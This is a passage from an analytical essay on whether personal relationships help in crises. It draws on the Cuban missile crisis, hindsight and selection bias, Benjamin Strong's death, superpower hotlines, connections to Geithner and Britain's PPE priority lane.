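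But Robert Kennedy's own authority came from a personal relationship. An attorney general does not normally negotiate about missiles, and Dobrynin took him seriously because he was the president's brother and, according to the cable, spent nearly all his time with him. The most valuable prior relationship in the crisis may therefore have been the one between the two Kennedys. It let the president make a promise through someone he trusted completely, without telling most of his own government.

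Dobrynin also has an advantage in any comparison because his meeting came last, when both sides were most afraid. A message sent through Bolshakov that night might have worked too. Fear certainly changed what Khrushchev would accept. On Thursday he told the Presidium that if the Soviet Union fired, the Americans would fire back, and he was prepared to give up missiles for a promise about Cuba. On Saturday the notes record doubts that the Americans would attack, and he added Turkey to his demands. By Sunday, after the loss of the U-2 and further signs of American preparations for war, he agreed to dismantle the missiles first and dealt with Dobrynin's report afterwards. Thomas Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, likewise attributes the retreat to both leaders' sense that events were getting out of control.

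## Hindsight and selection bias in case histories

Much of what historians know about personal relationships in a crisis comes from people who spoke or wrote after it ended, and knowing the outcome can make those relationships look more important than they were. Historians could correct Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis because President Kennedy had secretly taped the meetings, but most crises have no such recordings.

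### Knowing the outcome

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. A medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, which was false for most of them.

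In one group, students who weren't told the outcome gave the British an average 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who weren't told. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, participants who read that an outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who weren't told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

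The students also rated how much each fact in the account had mattered, on a scale from one to seven. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, against 4.3 from those who didn't know the outcome and 4.1 from those who thought the Gurkhas had won. A historian could treat a friendship between two negotiators the same way. If the talks succeed, it is easy to see how the friendship helped, and if they fail, the historian may not mention it.

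Some of this is ordinary learning, since a victory is evidence about the armies. But people can't easily disregard an outcome they know. When Fischhoff asked another class to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told it. A historian who simply resolves to ignore the ending will probably fail.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

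### Memoirs and remembered friendships

Hindsight also changes what people remember of their own earlier views. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. If a minister writes ten years after a crisis that she always knew she could rely on a colleague, she may likewise be remembering trust that formed later.

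Memoirists also have motives to exaggerate friendships that reflect well on their own judgement. Praising colleagues is easy, and they may return the praise in their own books. Officials whom their colleagues excluded can also overstate how much relationships mattered, by blaming personal coldness for decisions made on the merits. An enemy's memoir is therefore a useful check on who did what, but not necessarily on how much relationships mattered.

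Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers' Trust* risks the circular reasoning that Portes found in Putnam's work, which is to judge that two people were close because they cooperated. She holds that nobody can measure trust or predict it in advance, so she looks for signs of it, such as private appeals and officials' own talk of friendship. But one of her signs that trust was missing is a failure to cooperate when economic conditions favoured it. By that rule alone, a refusal between two friends would show that they weren't really friends, so no refusal could count against the theory.

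### Which crises leave accounts

Selection bias arises when the cases examined are not typical of all the relevant cases. Sahasrabuddhe explains that the surviving evidence influenced her choice of periods. She left out the debt crises of the 1980s and 1990s partly because central bankers had by then replaced letters with phone calls, and many witnesses were unavailable or remembered little. Extensive correspondence survives from the 1920s, but it includes warm letters because some governors were friends and wrote to each other. Two governors who cooperated through formal cables would have left much less evidence about their relationship.

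An invented example shows how far uneven records can mislead. Suppose that there are 100 crises in which the leaders had earlier ties and 100 in which they had none, and that 70 in each group end well. Ties therefore make no difference. Now suppose that accounts survive of only half the crises, as follows:

| Invented figures | Ended well | Ended badly | Share that ended well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crises with ties | 70 | 30 | 70% |
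| All crises without ties | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Surviving accounts, with ties | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Surviving accounts, without ties | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A careful historian who read every surviving account would conclude that ties raise the chance of success from 50% to 83%. One who read only about successes would find ties in 50 of the 70 cases, or 71%, and might also conclude that ties raise the chance of success.

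A general preference for success stories would not be enough to make prior ties look more useful than they were. Suppose that cases with ties and cases without them each included 70 successes and 30 failures, and that accounts survived of half the successes and a tenth of the failures in both groups. Each group would have 35 recorded successes and 3 recorded failures. The recorded success rate would be 92% in both groups, well above the true 70%, but ties would appear to make no difference.

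The false effect appears because the preference differs between the groups. Accounts survive of 71% of the successes with ties but only 29% of those without, and of 33% of the failures with ties but 67% of those without. Plausibly, this is because people like writing about a friendship that worked more than about a success between strangers who followed the rules. After a failure, investigators may be keen to report that the officials had never met, while old friends who failed together may prefer to keep quiet. Nobody knows the real survival rates, so we can't use the example to estimate the size of the bias, but the bias could in principle account for the whole apparent benefit of ties.

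### Reverse causation and confounding

Even a complete set of records could mislead because of reverse causation: cooperation also creates ties. Officials who expect to need each other arrange to meet, and people who get through a crisis together often become friends.

Shared interests cause a similar problem. Leaders of closely connected economies meet more often, as Sahasrabuddhe accepts, and they also have the most to lose from each other's crises. Showing that the friendship came before the crisis doesn't solve this, because the shared interest may have come before the friendship.

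Competence and rank can also help officials both form ties and succeed, so a study that compares well-connected officials with isolated ones may really be comparing senior, able people with everyone else.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to measure ties before anyone knows there will be a crisis, as the Iwanuma survey did before the tsunami. A finance ministry could ask its officials every year which person abroad they would phone first in a crisis and how much they trust that person. Diaries and call logs from before the crisis are a partial substitute, though people may call each other often only because their work requires it.

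Researchers can separate the effect of personal relationships from that of shared interests by comparing cases in which the parties had equally strong reasons to cooperate but only some of them already knew each other. Such comparisons are hard to find among governments, because two countries that matter equally to a lender usually differ in some other way.

Including failures helps only if researchers choose them properly. The invented record already contains 30 failures and still leads to the wrong conclusion. Researchers need to start from a list that doesn't depend on fame or outcome, such as every request for an emergency loan in a given decade, and investigate the obscure cases as thoroughly as the famous ones.

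Researchers should check memoirs against minutes, cables and letters from the time, though officials slant these too, especially if they expect others to read them.

The best evidence would come from natural experiments in which a death or a scheduled job rotation breaks ties for reasons unrelated to the crisis or its causes. Hjalmar Schacht's departure from the German central bank in 1930 doesn't qualify because he resigned over the plan for Germany's war reparations, which contributed to the later trouble. Montagu Norman's absence from the Bank of England in August 1931 doesn't qualify either, because he had a nervous breakdown while the bank was losing its reserves. A term of office that ends on a date fixed years earlier would be much better.

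### The death of Benjamin Strong

Benjamin Strong's death comes close to meeting these conditions. Strong, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and suffered from tuberculosis, stopped work in August 1928 and died that October. The Wall Street crash came a year later, so it can't have caused his death. Good evidence of his friendship with Norman also dates from well before the crisis. Seven years earlier, Strong wrote to Norman that he looked forward "with dread" to the day when a stranger would replace him.

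The best-known argument that Strong's death mattered rests on his ability and his authority over colleagues, and has little to do with this friendship. Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *Why Was Monetary Policy So Inept?*, argue that Strong would very likely have recognised the banking crisis of 1930 and had the standing to make the rest of the Federal Reserve act. After his death, power moved from New York to the other regional banks, and in March 1930 the committee that controlled purchases of government bonds grew from five members to twelve. Strong's successor, George Harrison, was a conciliatory lawyer, and the other governors repeatedly voted down his proposals. A test of whether the friendship mattered needs to exclude the effects of Strong's competence and rank.

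Other economists doubt that Strong's leadership would have made much difference. Peter Temin, quoted in Wheelock's *Monetary Policy in the Great Depression* (1992), called Strong's death "a minor event" in the history of the Depression. Strong's own statements support both views. In 1922 he wanted enough money and credit in the economy to avoid a depression of prices, but in 1926 he told Congress that using credit policy to stop a fall in prices that it hadn't caused "may do more harm than good".

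Wheelock also shows that the Federal Reserve continued to offset flows of gold and currency until late 1931, much as it had under Strong. This counts against the idea that his policies ended with his death. But offsetting these flows could not stop the money supply from falling once banks began to fail, and nobody can know whether Strong would have done more.

Some writers have been much more certain than this evidence allows. American Heritage says that Strong "would have known what to do, and he would have done it". The economist Irving Fisher told Congress in 1935 that he had "always believed" things would have been different if Strong had lived. But if Fisher already thought Strong's absence was dangerous in October 1929, a year after Strong's death, it didn't make him more cautious. He said that month that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", a forecast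 Sahasrabuddhe quotes in *Things Fall Apart*, a chapter of *Bankers' Trust*.

Sahasrabuddhe argues that Strong's friendships mattered too. Harrison was on good terms with Norman and spoke to him regularly, but in her view they lacked the intimacy and trust that had let Norman and Strong work around their governments. When Austria's largest bank got into trouble in May 1931, creditors argued over their shares and at first lent only $14 million. That July, Hans Luther, Schacht's successor in Germany, flew around Europe looking for $1 billion and failed to get it.

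One detail supports her view. Luther was so afraid of a snub that he avoided asking the Bank of France directly, and its governor, Clément Moret, said he couldn't understand why. But the French government wanted Germany to abandon a planned customs union with Austria and stop building two battleships, and a warmer relationship between Luther and Moret would not have removed those demands. Moret also got on better with Norman than his predecessor had, so one important personal relationship had improved while cooperation was failing.

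Cooperation may not have collapsed after Strong's death. Flores Zendejas and Nodari (2023), in *Central Bank Cooperation 1930-1932, A Reappraisal*, report that credits between central banks reached a record in 1931, at more than 3% of American GDP. They blame government interference for the failure to do more. Allen, reviewing *Bankers' Trust*, similarly doubts that even Strong could have resisted the finance ministries. The record lending may only reflect record need, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that central bankers had stopped helping each other.

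People at the time could see the same lending as a success. In August 1931 a newspaper report, *Credit Granted*, quoted Robert Kindersley, a director of the Bank of England, welcoming new French and American credits as a guarantee of "complete co-operation" among the central banks. He had an obvious reason to reassure the markets. Britain left the gold standard seven weeks later, and knowing that makes it hard to see the credits as he did.

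The timing also fits the friendship theory poorly. Flores Zendejas and Nodari note that historians usually place the peak of cooperation in 1927, when the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to help the pound. But according to American Heritage, Strong raised New York's rate to 5% in three steps in 1928 to restrain speculation. Higher American rates tend to draw money out of London, so American policy had become less helpful to Britain while Strong and Norman were still close friends.

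Strong's death removed a leader and a friend at once, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the effects of the two losses. A better test would be whether New York's dealings worsened more with governors who had been close to Strong, such as Norman and Schacht, than with those who had not, such as Émile Moreau of the Bank of France. Losing a strong leader should have hurt New York's dealings with all of them, while losing a friend should have hurt mainly its dealings with Norman and Schacht. But the crash disrupted all these dealings a year after Strong died, and Schacht and Moreau had both left office by the end of 1930. About twelve months of evidence from a handful of central banks is too little for a firm answer.

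## Comparisons of hotlines and personal relationships across crises

A hotline passes to each new officeholder, whereas Benjamin Strong's friendship with Montagu Norman ended when Strong died. But if contact in a crisis is useful mainly between people who already know each other, a hotline between strangers should achieve little.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958. The two governments agreed to one only after their messages were slow to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963) on 20 June 1963. Each government promised to keep the link working and to deliver any message promptly to its own head of government, but neither promised to reply.

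The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals, which print text. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each side prepared the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and the embassies delivered them. Simon and Simon explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) that the negotiators preferred text to speech because a hasty answer, an outburst or a mistranslation during a phone call could make matters worse.

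### Near-strangers in 1967

President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, hardly knew each other when they became the first leaders to use the hotline in a crisis. In February 1965 American planes had bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting its capital, and for the next two years he didn't answer Johnson's letters. They had only just agreed to correspond when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan on 5 June 1967. Over the next six days they exchanged 19 hotline messages.

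Some hotline messages clearly helped. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that the forces he was sending to the scene were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had. When Egypt accused American planes of joining the attack, Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviets asked their own ships, and the charge disappeared from Soviet media. Kosygin could verify this without having to trust Johnson.

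The hotline also carried the most serious threat of the war, Kosygin's warning on 10 June that the Soviet Union would take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. According to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, his message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, arrived four minutes later and reached Johnson at 9:05. Johnson's reply went out at 9:39. The leaders had exchanged six messages by noon.

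The governments at each end caused more delay than the hotline equipment did. On 6 June Kosygin sent a message about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently settled its contents. On 10 June a KGB officer had lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union intervened, but the lunch came too late to affect the exchange.

In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, Simon and Simon (2020) argue that the hotline let the two leaders act for a few days as if they trusted each other. They treat Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, as a turn towards cooperation. But in their 2017 paper they described it as vague and lacking urgency, and suggested that the Soviets had drafted it in advance to gain time. Because the same scholars have read the message both ways, the wording of the messages can't establish that the hotline created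 trust.

### Better acquaintances in 1971 and 1973

President Richard Nixon first used the hotline on 12 December 1971, to press the Soviet Union over India's war with Pakistan. His adviser Henry Kissinger wrote in a memoir extract in Time that the Soviet embassy's communications were faster by then, but that the hotline conveyed urgency. Nixon sent his message at 11:30 a.m., but the reply in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* (1971) didn't arrive until 5 a.m. the next day. In it the Soviet leaders wrote only that they were still clarifying the situation in India.

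Nixon proposed continuing through "established confidential channels" in his *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* (1971). The main channel was a series of private talks between Kissinger and Ambassador Dobrynin, which Kissinger describes in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* as the principal venue for US-Soviet relations from 1971.

By the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had held two summits and written to each other often. They exchanged 30 messages that month, but Simon and Simon count only eight on the hotline. Brezhnev first used the hotline on 23 October, when Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire the two governments had arranged. Notes to Brezhnev's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) show that Nixon replied 34 minutes after the letter arrived.

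Brezhnev sent his most dangerous message of the war through ordinary diplomatic channels. On 24 October he proposed sending a joint Soviet and American force to Egypt, and wrote that if Nixon refused, the Soviet Union might have to act alone. Kissinger took this as a threat, and the United States put its forces on higher alert. Simon and Simon think that Brezhnev had relied on Nixon's trust, and that Nixon would probably have read the letter more calmly than Kissinger did. If so, Brezhnev's friendship with Nixon didn't help because Nixon wasn't the one deciding how to respond.

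Nixon's account doesn't support this. In his memoirs, quoted in the notes to *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Nixon calls the letter perhaps the most serious threat to US-Soviet relations since the Cuban missile crisis and recalls asking for a firm reaction. He may have been defending a decision that others made in his name. With Nixon in the middle of the Watergate scandal, Kissinger said on the phone that night that the Soviets wouldn't have taken on "a functioning President".

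Brezhnev used the hotline again two days later. Nixon's reply, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, quoted the threat but had "promptly" where the American text of the letter had "jointly", so it left out Brezhnev's offer to act together. Communicating in writing evidently didn't prevent this kind of slip.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

China and the United States agreed on a phone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, to which they added video in 2015. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe a series of crises in which the Americans called and the Chinese did not answer, or answered late:

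- In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
- In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
- In 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor America's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his counterpart.
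- In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused Austin's call. His ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

One explanation is that China withholds contact on purpose to keep American commanders cautious. On this view, commanders would take more risks with their ships and planes near China if they expected a phone call to settle any accident. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and an early call might waste that chance.

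Another explanation is that Chinese officials can't talk until the top leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. A junior officer who spoke to the Americans before then could be accused of being under foreign influence. The 12-hour delay in 2001 seems to fit this explanation better. The seatbelt argument also fits the balloon incident poorly, since the balloon was Chinese and in American airspace, and answering Austin's call would hardly have encouraged American patrols near China. It fits Pelosi's visit better, because Beijing wanted Washington to see such visits as dangerous.

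The two explanations lead to different advice. The researcher Christian Ruhl proposes a text link that lets the recipient confirm receipt of a message without replying. This would help if an official is waiting for instructions, but not if China's leaders want the Americans to remain unsure.

China readily negotiates new communication links once a crisis has passed. In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up more military channels. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual and expect little from this one.

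### General Milley and General Li

The best-known success on the US–China defence link came after American intelligence suggested in October 2020 that China feared an attack before the US presidential election. On 30 October, and again on 8 January 2021, Milley told General Li Zuocheng, the head of China's joint staff, that no attack was coming. The two men had met in Beijing in 2016, as a photograph in Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials* shows.

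A book later described Milley's calls with Li as secret, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), and Milley responded with a detailed timeline for Congress. He was defending himself, but the details suggest the calls were less personal than their reputation. In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, he wrote that he could reach Li only through the defence link, and that a call took "days if not weeks" to arrange through the American embassy. He testified that eight people sat in on the first call and 11 on the second, according to Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021).

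Milley called Li eight days after the defence secretary, Mark Esper, told him to. By then, lower-ranking officials from both countries had talked, and a Chinese military spokesman had said publicly that Esper had given assurances. Milley was therefore at least partly repeating what Beijing had already heard. Freeman and McFarland also give some credit to participants in track-two talks, who had told the Pentagon about China's fears.

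In early November Milley's staff asked for another call on the 18th. His timeline shows no such call, and the two men didn't speak again until after the Chinese asked for a conversation on 31 December.

In August 2022, Milley couldn't reach Li during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, even though Li held the same post as in 2020, the two men had been speaking since 2019, and the link between them hadn't changed. The most likely explanation is that in 2020 China wanted to hear that it was safe, while in 2022 it wanted to show its anger.

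### Trust between leaders who meet

A few video calls with staff listening may not build enough of a relationship to test the claim fairly. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* reviews two books about closer contact. In *Face-to-face Diplomacy*, Marcus Holmes uses neuroscience to argue that leaders can judge each other's intentions better when they meet in person. In *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler argues that meetings can create a bond that changes how each leader interprets the other's actions. His examples include Ronald Reagan's private sessions with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva.

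Only one of Wheeler's three cases ended in that kind of trust and an agreement. One reviewer, Stein, calls his conditions "extraordinarily demanding", since leaders must already be open to the idea that each side is arming out of fear of the other. Leaders that open-minded might have reached agreement without becoming close. Officials who weren't at the meetings don't share the bond and may object strongly to what their leader concludes from it.

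A hotline can also help build a relationship. In 1986 Gorbachev used the Moscow-Washington hotline to send Reagan a 15-page handwritten letter. Eszter Simon says in *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?* that the letter contributed to the two leaders' good personal relations.

### How the channels differ

| | Moscow–Washington hotline | US–China defence link | Personal back channel |
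|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to transmit; replies took from about 5 minutes (1967) to over 17 hours (1971) | Days or weeks to arrange a call | Varies; one report took most of a day to reach Soviet leaders in 1962 |
| Authority | Head of government | Minister or general under orders | Depends on the go-between's standing with the leader |
| Authentication | Codes identify the government | Video shows the speaker | Each person knows the other, but may not know whom he speaks for |
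| Secrecy | Private text, though Moscow disclosed in 1967 that it was using the link | Staff on both sides listen | Few people know, and there may be no record |
| Staff changes | Link continues | Link continues | Tie usually ends |
| Willingness to answer | Both sides replied in 1967, 1971 and 1973 | China often refuses | Go-betweens kept meeting during the 1962 crisis |

The hotline's codes show which government sent a message, but not who wrote it. Kissinger and an aide drafted Nixon's message in 1971, and in 1967 Kosygin asked several times whether Johnson was really at the other end. In a back channel, people know whom they are talking to but can be wrong about whom that person speaks for, as John Scali was when he had lunch with Feklisov in 1962.

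The two governments have added satellite links to the hotline, then fax and, in 2008, email (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Barack Obama reportedly used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Simon and Simon (2024) studied the messages between Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev and concluded that when a leader repeatedly breaks a hotline's unwritten rules, the hotline may survive only if that leader leaves office.

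### Whether a hotline needs people who know each other

Johnson and Kosygin, who didn't trust each other, corresponded only by hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. During the 1973 war, Nixon and Brezhnev mostly used other channels until their trust began to fail. This suggests that a hotline can partly replace a personal relationship. But the other channels were also faster by 1973, so speed rather than trust could explain the change. Simon and Simon chose two crises that ended well, so their cases can't show how often a hotline between strangers fails.

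Miller cites an analysis which found that hotlines work only if each side trusts the person at the other end to want the crisis resolved. This takes much less trust than friendship does. Johnson and Kosygin could each believe that the other didn't want a nuclear war, even if they had never met or didn't like each other. A hotline can therefore be useful between leaders who don't know each other, and Li's silence in 2022 shows that knowing someone isn't enough to get them to answer a call.

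No statistical study seems to have compared many crises with and without a hotline. There are few cases, and even their number is uncertain. In 2017, Simon and Simon knew of 11 episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, while Eszter Simon later put the number at about 18. Leaders also tend to use a hotline in the worst crises, so a simple comparison would make it look harmful. A fairer study would compare equally serious crises between the same two countries before and after they set up a link. At least eight other pairs of leaders have had a hotline, but governments keep most of the messages secret.

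## Evidence on the costs of managing crises through insiders

When officials in a crisis rely on people they know, those people may do better than equally deserving outsiders, as the neighbourhoods that kept trailers away did in New Orleans. A hotline does not favour the officeholder's friends, because it reaches whoever holds the office. The rescue of American banks offers a way to estimate how much money a personal connection to an official is worth.

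### What investors expected from Geithner

At about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would make Timothy Geithner his Treasury secretary. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, examined the share prices of financial firms whose executives had connections to Geithner. Relative to other financial firms, these firms had gained about 6% by the end of Monday, the first full trading day after the leak, and about 12% after ten trading days.

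These figures are abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that its usual relationship with the market doesn't explain. For firm $i$ on day $t$,

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{mt}),$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on the firm's shares and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the S&P 500 index. The researchers estimated $\hat\alpha_i$ and $\hat\beta_i$ from 250 earlier trading days. Suppose a bank's shares normally rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%, and $\hat\alpha_i$ is zero. If the market rises 4%, we would expect the bank to rise 6%, so a rise of 10% is an abnormal return of 4%. Adding up the daily figures gives the cumulative abnormal return.

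Shares in firms that had met Geithner beat the others by 37 percentage points by the tenth trading day, but the market was rallying and these shares tended to swing more than most. Allowing for that cut the gap to about 16 points. The estimate fell to 12.4% when each connected firm was compared with a weighted mixture of unconnected firms whose shares had previously behaved like its own.

The researchers counted each firm's meetings with Geithner in his official diary from January 2007 to January 2009. Citigroup had the most, with 34. They also looked for personal links, such as a seat on the same charity's board, and separately counted every firm based in New York City as connected. The diary is a doubtful measure of friendship, because the head of the New York Fed would meet more often with banks in trouble. But when the researchers used only meetings from 2007, before the worst of the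 crisis, the effect on the first full trading day remained. The ten-day effect wasn't statistically significant in the regressions that counted meetings, whether they used the full diary or only 2007.

The government also rescued Citigroup on the Sunday between the leak and the official announcement. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers dropped the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. That left only 12 connected firms by the diary measure and eight by the personal one, so a few companies could strongly affect the estimates.

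Connected firms didn't do especially well when the government rescued Bear Stearns or the insurer AIG, so they don't seem to have been firms that rise on any news of a bailout. Their shares fell in January 2009, when unpaid taxes threatened Geithner's confirmation, though this estimate is less precise. The effect of connections to Geithner is harder to separate from that of connections to Lawrence Summers, whom Obama named as his chief White House economic adviser on the same day as Geithner, because the two men's connections overlapped heavily. Connections to Geithner still predicted gains when the researchers controlled for connections to Summers and other candidates, but with more uncertainty.

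Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong, so none of this proves that Geithner did anyone a favour. Acemoglu and his co-authors reject corruption as an explanation and write in a VoxEU column that their study doesn't suggest anything improper. They think investors expected that Geithner, who had to act fast, would take advice from people he knew and hire them. He did hire from Wall Street, including a former Goldman Sachs lobbyist as chief of staff. But when the Treasury announced its terms for a further rescue of Citigroup in February 2009, the bank's common shares fell, so its shareholders had presumably hoped for better terms. To show favouritism, a study would have to compare the terms that connected and unconnected banks with similar problems received.

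### Connections and the bank rescue money

Acemoglu and colleagues cite Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura's finding that politically connected firms were more likely to receive money from TARP, the bank rescue programme, and afterwards performed worse than unconnected ones. If connections had only helped officials identify sound banks, the connected recipients should have performed at least as well. But those connections were to Congress, so the finding doesn't explain why shares in firms connected to Geithner rose.

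Connections may also have given bankers early information. Akin, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Political Connections and Informed Trading*, studied 225 banks that received TARP money and 1,062 of their board members. They counted a board member as connected if he or she had previously worked for a financial regulator, the Treasury or Congress. In banks with at least one connected member, heavier share buying by insiders before the bank's rescue was associated with larger abnormal returns after the announcement. Other banks showed no such pattern. Within the same bank, only the connected members' purchases predicted the gains.

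The researchers used a freedom-of-information request to find out how much money each bank had asked for. Shares rose more when a bank got a larger fraction of what it asked for, and insiders at connected banks had bought more shares in those cases. This is consistent with a leak from officials, but a former regulator might also have been better than her colleagues at guessing what the Treasury would decide. Because every bank in the sample received money, the study can't show whether connections helped banks to get it. It does suggest that people who receive the early, confidential information that makes ties useful in a crisis may use it for private profit.

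### Britain's priority lane for protective equipment

In spring 2020 the British government urgently needed masks, gowns and gloves. After ministers appealed to businesses, officials received 25,000 offers in 15 weeks, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. Officials considered offers that came through people in or close to government more credible or more urgent, and set up a separate route for them, the High Priority Lane. The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists ministers' offices, members of Parliament, officials and senior health staff among those who could refer a supplier.

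The campaign site NHS For Sale gives the audit office's full figures. In the lane for referred suppliers, 47 of 493 (9.5%) won contracts, compared with 104 of the 14,892 other suppliers (0.7%). Referred suppliers were therefore about 14 times as likely to win a contract. Officials later found they had missed some of the lane's successful suppliers, and a correction by the health minister Karin Smyth (2025) raised their number to 52.

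The government replied that it had applied the same criteria to everyone and that nearly 90% of referred offers had failed (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The failure rate is no defence, because more than 99% of the other suppliers failed. Applying the same criteria is a better defence, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment when some suppliers wait longer. If officials assess one firm's gowns on the second day and another firm's equally good gowns on the twentieth, they may have bought enough before they reach the later offer.

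The gap in success rates could still have an innocent explanation if the people making referrals had picked out better suppliers. One official, Max Cairnduff, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that people had believed this at the time. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition's *Covid-19 Inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* (2026) reports that the lane's contracts failed at three times the rate of others and cost 80% more per unit. The coalition campaigns on the issue, and prices changed so fast that a contract's date could explain part of the cost difference. The failure rate is stronger evidence than the cost, because a good referral system should have produced fewer failures.

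The High Court ruled in January 2022 that the lane was unlawful, a decision mentioned in Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 5 report* (2026). The judge found that the lane breached the duty to treat bidders equally, but that the two suppliers in the case would very likely have won their contracts anyway.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar view in July 2026, finding that the lane was "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government" (quoted in Transparency International UK, 2026). The inquiry found no evidence of corruption in the awards, according to *Procurement in a Nutshell*, a summary by the law firm Ward Hadaway. The inquiry's own *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames a lack of readiness, not bad intentions. It also reports that almost £10 billion of the £15 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted, but these figures cover all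 purchases, most of which did not go through the lane.

The same summary praises British embassies for using their contacts abroad to find suppliers. These contacts added sellers whom London might not have found, whereas the lane moved some sellers ahead of others who had already come forward.

### Groupthink

Insiders who gain nothing personally can still make poor decisions together. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure come to value agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and shield the leader from unwelcome facts. His best-known example is the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. One of President Kennedy's advisers later regretted having said so little in the meetings.

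Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis 18 months later, when Kennedy encouraged open argument and sometimes stayed away so that his advisers would speak freely. Many of the same men took part in both decisions, so their closeness can't explain why one was bad and the other good. The way Kennedy ran the meetings is a more likely explanation. But even the missile crisis wasn't a clear example of open debate, since Kennedy offered to remove the missiles from Turkey against most of the advice he heard, and hid the offer from most of the advisers who had opposed it.

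Janis also chose decisions whose results he already knew, so the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured may have affected his analysis. Researchers who later tried to test the theory more directly found little evidence that closeness mattered. Matie Flowers (1977) gave a problem to teams of acquaintances and teams of strangers, under leaders who either invited discussion or pushed their own solution. Teams whose leaders pushed their own solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, while acquaintance made little difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded historians' accounts of ten government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion did not.

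A review by Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) partly supports Janis. Pooling earlier experiments, they found that cohesion tended to harm decisions when it came from members' liking for one another and to help when it came from commitment to the task. This suggests that joint exercises may prepare a group for a crisis better than dinners and retreats. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) also found that American presidents got better results in international crises when their advisers had followed sounder procedures. However, their coders relied on histories written by people who knew how each crisis had ended.

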